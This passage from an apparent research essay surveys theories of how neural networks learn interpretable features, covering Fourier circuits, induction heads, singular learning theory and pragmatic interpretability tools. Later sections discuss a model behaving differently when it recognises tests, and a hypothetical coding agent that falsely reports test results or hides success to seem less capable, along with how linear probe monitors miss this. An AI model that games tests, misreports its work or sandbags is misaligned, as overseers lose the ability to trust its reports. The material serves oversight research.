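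Next they rewrite the weights as sums of waves. Let $U_j$, $V_j$ and $W_j$ be the strengths of the waves in $u$, $v$ and $w$ that complete $j$ cycles over the $p$ possible values. A neuron's average margin is then proportional to

$$U_1V_1W_1\cos\delta_1 + U_2V_2W_2\cos\delta_2 + \cdots$$

with one term for each frequency up to $(p-1)/2$. The angle $\delta_j$ depends on how the three waves are shifted, and it is zero in the best case. Each frequency then contributes the product of three wave strengths, while the limit on weight size applies to the sum of their squares. If a neuron divides its weight size equally among $k$ frequencies, each strength shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$ and each product by $k^{3/2}$. The $k$ products then add up to only $1/\sqrt{k}$ of what a single frequency would give. Two frequencies yield 71 per cent of the margin of one, and four yield 50 per cent. The best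 neuron therefore uses a single frequency.

The last step returns to the worst case. Neurons with frequency $\zeta$ can together give each answer a score proportional to

$$\cos\frac{2\pi\zeta(a+b-c)}{p}$$

For $p = 5$ and $\zeta = 1$, the right answer scores 1, its two neighbours score 0.31 and the other two answers score −0.81. Adding neurons with $\zeta = 2$ raises the right answer's score to 2 and gives every wrong answer a score of exactly −0.5. When all wrong answers tie, their average score equals their highest, so the network that is best on average is also best in the worst case. Morwani and colleagues prove that with at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, every network with the largest margin has only single-frequency neurons and uses every frequency from 1 to $(p-1)/2$.

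In their experiments, networks of this kind came close to the predicted margin, and nearly all of each neuron's strength was in one frequency. In ReLU networks with an ordinary weight penalty, the share was about 90 per cent. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the theorem to sums of more than two numbers.

These neurons have sparse weights, with few non-zero coefficients when written as waves, but they are active for almost every pair of numbers because $(u_a + v_b)^2$ is almost always positive. The result for locality is also mixed. Each frequency has its own neurons, but for $p = 71$ the complete solution needs all 35 frequencies, and all of them contribute to every answer. The theorem also does not favour small groups of neurons. Its measure of weight size is the sum of the cubes of the neurons' sizes, and a neuron's output also grows with the cube of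 its size, so dividing the same output among more neurons does not increase the measure.

The margin argument identifies the best network but does not show that gradient descent reaches it. Kunin and colleagues analyze how a similar network trains with squared error and small starting weights. They represent each number by a shifted copy of a fixed pattern and show that the network learns the waves in this pattern from strongest to weakest. The minimum wait before the network learns a wave grows with the inverse cube of the wave's strength, so halving the strength makes the minimum wait eight times as long, other things being equal. Their derivation assumes that all the neurons for one frequency become active together. In the standard set-up, where each number has its own input, all the waves are equally strong, so the data do not determine an order.

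### Induction heads

Induction is closer to what language models do. In the usual mechanism, a head in one layer records at each position which token came before it. A head in a later layer then finds a position where the recorded token matches the current token, and copies the token at that position. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves that gradient descent produces this mechanism in a simplified two-layer transformer trained on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before.

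The proof relies on the fact that the gradient for the first layer's attention is largest for pairs of positions that carry the most information about each other. In these sequences, a token shares more information with the token just before it than with any earlier one, so the head learns to attend one position back. Once it does, the second layer can learn to search for matches.

Unlike the results about silent neurons, this proof derives the function of a head from the data. But the simplified model is too small to show how many heads a larger model would use. Venkatesh had to remove 22 heads from Pythia 1.4B before its performance on induction fell by 80 per cent, and the proof does not predict that number even roughly.

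### Whether training minimises complexity

A more general explanation would be that training finds the least complex network that fits the data, and that such networks have sparse features and small circuits. This remains a conjecture, partly because nobody has established which measure of complexity is relevant. Zhang and colleagues count effective units, Morwani and colleagues measure weight size, and Peng and colleagues use flatness. These measures may favour different networks.

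Another approach measures how common each function is among random networks. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes a 2018 study by Valle-Pérez and colleagues, who estimated how often random weights that fit the training data perfectly would produce each function. These frequencies correlated well with the odds that ordinary training would produce that function. But a preference for some functions over others cannot explain a network's internal organisation, because many different circuits can compute the same function. For example, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits for XOR in a single small network.

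The conjecture has its strongest support in modular addition, where a precise measure of weight size does select a structured solution. Morwani and colleagues note that other networks fit all the data with no such structure in their weights, but these have smaller margins. The proof relies on the symmetry of modular addition, so it is unknown whether anything similar holds for language.

The same data and architecture can also yield a sparse or a spread-out solution, depending on the starting weights. In a diagonal linear network, each input $x_i$ has its own coefficient, which is the product of two weights, $\beta_i = u_iv_i$. Kunin and colleagues prove that their alternating scheme describes the training of such networks exactly in the limit of very small starting weights. Suppose the only training example has inputs $(2, 1)$ and target 2, so any coefficients with $2\beta_1 + \beta_2 =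 2$ give zero loss. From very small weights, the first coefficient grows faster and fits the target before the second has left zero, which gives $(1, 0)$. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ instead start large and equal, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ start at zero, both coefficients move in proportion to their gradients and end at $(0.8, 0.4)$.

Much larger networks can behave like the second case. Simon and colleagues explain that extremely wide networks train in the lazy way under a standard rule for the size of the starting weights, learning the task through many tiny adjustments spread across all their weights. It is unclear how closely real language models resemble this limit. However, Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits in weight-sparse transformers than in ordinary ones, which suggests that ordinary training does not minimise the number of connections a task uses.

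## What a derivation from learning dynamics would have to show, and whether interpretability needs one

No theory of training yet derives a statement about features or circuits from ordinary text and an ordinary transformer. Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. By these standards, a derivation of interpretability's assumptions would need a formal definition of a feature, premises that describe only the data, the architecture and the optimiser, a prediction of something interpretability researchers measure, and a statement of when the result fails.

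### Definitions, premises, predictions and limits

A derivation must not start from a definition of "feature" that already assumes linearity. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as any subspace of a representation and treats its meaning as a separate empirical question. The representation may be the activations themselves or the output of a learned map applied to them. This definition is precise, but it makes every feature linear in the chosen representation. A derivation would still have to show that each variable a network uses occupies a low-dimensional subspace of the original activations.

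Simon and colleagues accept interim assumptions about weights and dynamics as long as theory eventually explains them. The superposition argument doesn't meet this standard for sparsity, because it assumes that features are rare without explaining why. Yang and colleagues' account of linear directions comes closer, since it starts from the similarities among inputs and targets, but its exact results cover only simplified networks.

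A good prediction gives a number before anyone measures it. For sparsity, a theory might use how often a property occurs in text to predict how often the corresponding feature is active, both in a trained network and in an untrained copy. For locality, it might predict how many attention heads researchers must remove before induction breaks down. Venkatesh's counts ranged from 2 to 28, so a theory that predicted them all correctly would be hard to dismiss as luck.

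Simon and colleagues expect the theory to break down in "many small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases", and they favour accurate predictions of averages over guarantees for the worst case. If such a theory showed that 95 per cent of a model's features keep nearly the same direction in every context, it would justify using linear tools by default. But a researcher monitoring one feature, such as one for deception, still wouldn't know whether it was among the other 5 per cent. To be useful for monitoring, the theory would need to specify the conditions under which it fails, and researchers would need to be able to check those conditions for a particular feature.

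### Complexity and singular learning theory

Two of the open directions that Simon and colleagues list are relevant to these requirements. Open Direction 3 is to determine whether deep learning minimises some precise notion of complexity among functions with low loss, and whether sparse features and circuits are the solution to that minimisation. Candidate measures of complexity include the size of the weights, the size of the circuit, and Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes a function.

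Kolmogorov complexity depends only on the function a network computes, so it cannot favour one circuit over another that computes the same function, though a preference for small weights can. A complexity measure must therefore depend on how the network implements the function if it is to explain locality.

Open Direction 4 is to define features, circuits and mechanisms from first principles, so that researchers can use the definitions to evaluate the assumptions. If training minimises a known measure of complexity, researchers might be able to define features as the units of the simplest solution, then check whether those units are linear, local or sparse.

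Developmental interpretability pursues the same goal by another route. It grew out of mechanistic interpretability and describes training as a sequence of phase transitions, using the singular learning theory of the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. This theory is Bayesian: instead of following one set of weights, it calculates how probable each region of weight space is, given the data. With $n$ training examples, the most probable region is the one with the lowest

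$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

$L$ is the lowest average loss in the region. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how quickly the set of weights that meet a required loss shrinks as that loss approaches $L$. For example, with two weights, each between −1 and 1, a loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ gives $\lambda = 1$, and 0.008 per cent of weight settings have a loss below 0.0001. A loss of $(w_1w_2)^2$ gives $\lambda = 1/2$, and 5.6 per cent of settings have a loss below 0.0001. A low $\lambda$ indicates a simple solution, in the sense that many weight settings come close to its loss.

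Phase transitions follow from the formula. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.10 and a $\lambda$ of 2, while another has a loss of 0.09 and a $\lambda$ of 10. The first region, which is simpler, is more probable until there are about 7,100 examples, after which the second becomes more probable because its loss is lower.

This makes $\lambda$ a candidate for the complexity measure sought in Open Direction 3. But it is a single number for a whole region of weight space, so it doesn't identify individual features. Transitions that occur as the amount of data grows also need not match the stages of a single training run. Simon and colleagues see developmental interpretability as an allied field with different tools.

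### Objections to seeking a theory

One objection is that the models theorists can solve are far too simple to teach us anything about language models. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of whole language models will take considerable time, but reply that theories of small parts are already useful. For example, theorists have worked out how to scale a network's settings so that the best learning rate stays nearly constant as the network gets wider, which lets engineers tune a small network and reuse the result on a large one. This is a success, but engineers can check a learning rate by watching the loss, and researchers have no equally simple way to check whether the features of a large model behave like those of a solvable one.

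Other critics say that the field needs a theory of data instead. In support of this view, different networks often learn similar representations, and the similarity increases as networks get larger and perform better, which suggests that much of the structure comes from the data. However, Simon and colleagues cite work by Gröger and colleagues (2026) in which this convergence depends crucially on how researchers measure similarity. Simon and colleagues reply that the field needs both theories, and Fu and colleagues' experiments with numbers support that reply. The transformer and the LSTM learned from the same text, but linear probes could read remainders only from the transformer's number vectors, a difference that the data alone cannot explain.

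A third worry is that a theory of weights and gradients will never explain meaning. Simon and colleagues concede that learning mechanics alone would be too low-level to do so. They compare it to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. But a derivation of linearity doesn't have to define "deception". It can use the statistics of examples that people have labelled to predict the geometry of the model's representations. The choice of labels still matters, as researchers found when they replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours" in studying the Othello network.

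A final objection is that AI systems may understand themselves before people do. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful, that AI working in isolation is unlikely to solve the problem suddenly, and that human oversight requires a theory people can follow. The second reply is a forecast that fast progress in AI could overturn. The third would still hold, because even if an AI system produced a correct proof that features are linear, someone would have to check that the proof's premises and definition of a feature fit the model in use.

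### Judging tools by results

Many researchers think interpretability can do without such a theory. Simon and colleagues describe a recent split between an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full explanatory science, and a pragmatic camp, which wants targeted interventions for particular problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) presents the pragmatic case on behalf of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which has given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team now bases its work on proxy tasks, measurable problems whose solution would be evidence of progress towards the real goal.

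The team's experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) explains the change. It spent much of 2024 on them, partly on reducing reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, without knowing what a lower error meant for understanding a model. It learned more from a practical test that required no theory of features. The researchers had predicted that a probe built on a few SAE latents would generalise better to unfamiliar data than other probes, and the test showed that this was mostly false.

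Their main success story comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of existing tests, but it was also good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The intervention was useful without any proof that awareness of tests is a single direction. But to treat the 8 per cent as evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, we have to assume that the vector changed that suspicion and little else. This assumption is the intervention notion of linear representation, and the rate alone cannot confirm it.

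Judging a tool by its held-out performance also assumes that the held-out data resemble the cases in which people will use it. This is often doubtful in safety work, because the most important cases are rare or have not happened yet.

A commenter on the DeepMind team's post objected that nobody could have named the uses of Newton's mechanics in advance, so choosing research by its expected payoff may exclude the most important discoveries. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The pragmatic approach leaves some room for curiosity. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the same change, recommends time-limited exploratory work in promising settings.

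Lindsey attributes the similar move at Anthropic to the needs of current safety work. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that only read a model's text may miss more. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. People investigating incidents also need to know what led a model to act as it did.

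### What the new tools still assume

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool from Anthropic that translates activations into text. It consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The first receives an activation vector in place of a word's vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second reads only this text and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate:

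$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the text, and $\mathrm{AR}$ is the copy that reconstructs $h$ from $z$. The trained versions explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations. This loss does not require the text to be readable or true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep it readable by first training both copies on summaries of the original text and then penalising large departures from that starting point.

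The tool has no dictionary of directions and uses a whole transformer as its reader, so it can describe nonlinear features. It also does not require features to be rarely active, although its few paragraphs of output can mention only a limited number of things. It still assumes a weak form of locality, because it reads one layer at one token and can miss information stored elsewhere.

Researchers rely on linearity again when they use the tool to steer, because they add a vector to the model's activation. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of the activation so that it mentioned a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended only about half the time. They suggest that the planned rhyme may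 matter most in another layer, may extend over several tokens, or may be lost in the reconstruction. Another possibility is that adding a single vector is the wrong way to change it.

Allowing nonlinear readers also has a drawback. Sutter and colleagues proved that a flexible enough map can find variables a network never uses, and a language model is a very flexible reader. It can infer things from traces in the activation or make up plausible details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that some descriptions contained false claims about the input, such as naming a king the text did not mention, though the general theme was usually right. Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the tool may invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor.

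Other new tools remain fully linear. The Jacobian lens reads concepts from a model's middle layers by estimating how small changes there affect later activations, averaged over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations, fitting a separate map to each group, and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readings. The result is still one linear map for each layer. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, the original lens revealed a sparse workspace of concepts that the model can put into words. Sparsity was found in that work rather than assumed, but the finding depends on a linear tool.

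### Declaring and testing the assumptions

Researchers can state their assumptions and try to disprove them, instead of waiting for a derivation or relying on results alone. Lin and Liu propose that any paper with a causal claim should say so in its abstract, name the strategy that supports the claim, list the assumptions in a numbered section, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false. They borrow this practice from econometrics.

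The audit that found no such section in ten papers also checked how the papers supported their claims. Lin and Liu judged that none contained a test that could refute its assumptions, though three examined how sensitive the results were. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three did so in part. The other two kept the score separate from the causal claim, and both were studies of how methods fail.

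Of the 30 papers in the follow-up, between 19 and 26 made the same substitution, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the two coders. It was most common in work on sparse autoencoders (all six papers, even by the stricter count) and least common in work on activation patching (two of seven). These figures are rough, because the coders agreed only 57 per cent of the time about how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. Some judgements are also harsh. Lin and Liu record no test of assumptions in the study of indirect objects in GPT-2 small, although Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that would show their circuit to be incomplete, and reported finding some.

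Disclosing assumptions could help researchers test them sooner. Early work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assumed, without saying so, that there is one correct dictionary to recover. In 2025 Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. If the earlier papers had stated the assumption, readers would have known what to test. Lin and Liu acknowledge that sections disclosing assumptions could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for real tests.

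In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and compare it with explicit rival hypotheses. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. The same error is easy to make with a large dictionary. If a random latent has a one in a thousand chance of passing a test for some concept, a search through 16,384 latents will produce about 16 false matches.

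Joshi and colleagues ask when a result will hold on new data. For example, changing a model's activations may make it refuse more often on the prompts tested but still fail against a new jailbreak. What researchers can learn also depends on what varies in their data. If sentiment and topic always change together, researchers cannot separate them, and a direction labelled "sentiment" may stop working on data where the two vary independently.

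### A monitor that reads half of a property

AI companies already use activations to look for misuse. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes probes from Google DeepMind that match or outperform a prompted language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the probes and passing 8 per cent of traffic on to Gemini produces fewer errors than using Gemini alone. DeepMind's probes use activations from a single middle layer, while Anthropic's use all layers and so depend less on locality.

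A hypothetical monitor shows what can go wrong if linearity fails. Suppose a coding agent runs tests and reports whether they passed, and the monitor should flag dishonest reports. At the layer the monitor reads, the agent stores the test result along one direction and the content of the report along another at right angles to it, but has no direction for a mismatch between them. The developers train a linear probe on honest and false reports of success.

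| Tests | Report | Dishonest | In the training data | Probe's verdict | Cases in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | "Passed" | No | Yes | No flag | 700 |
| Failed | "Passed" | Yes | Yes | Flag | 40 |
| Failed | "Failed" | No | No | Flag | 250 |
| Passed | "Failed" | Yes | No | No flag | 10 |

The simplest probe that fits these data detects only whether the tests failed. It classifies held-out examples of the same two kinds perfectly. In use, it flags 290 runs, of which only 40 are dishonest. It also misses all ten runs in which the agent conceals a success, perhaps to appear less capable than it is. A larger model could review the flagged runs and clear the 250 honest reports, but it would not receive those ten because the probe never flagged them.

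Moving the threshold does not help, because the probe gives an honest report of failure the same score as a false report of success. No other linear probe on that layer can classify all four cases correctly either, just as no linear probe could compute a disc's colour in the Othello network from whose turn it was and whether the disc belonged to that player.

If the developers add the two missing kinds of example, they will see the problem, because a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right. They could switch to a nonlinear probe, which can combine the two facts, or look for a later layer where the agent has computed the mismatch itself. If a theory of training predicted which combinations of facts a network represents as directions, they would know in advance where a linear probe is safe. Without one, they have to test the combinations for each property they monitor, and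 repeat the tests whenever the model changes.
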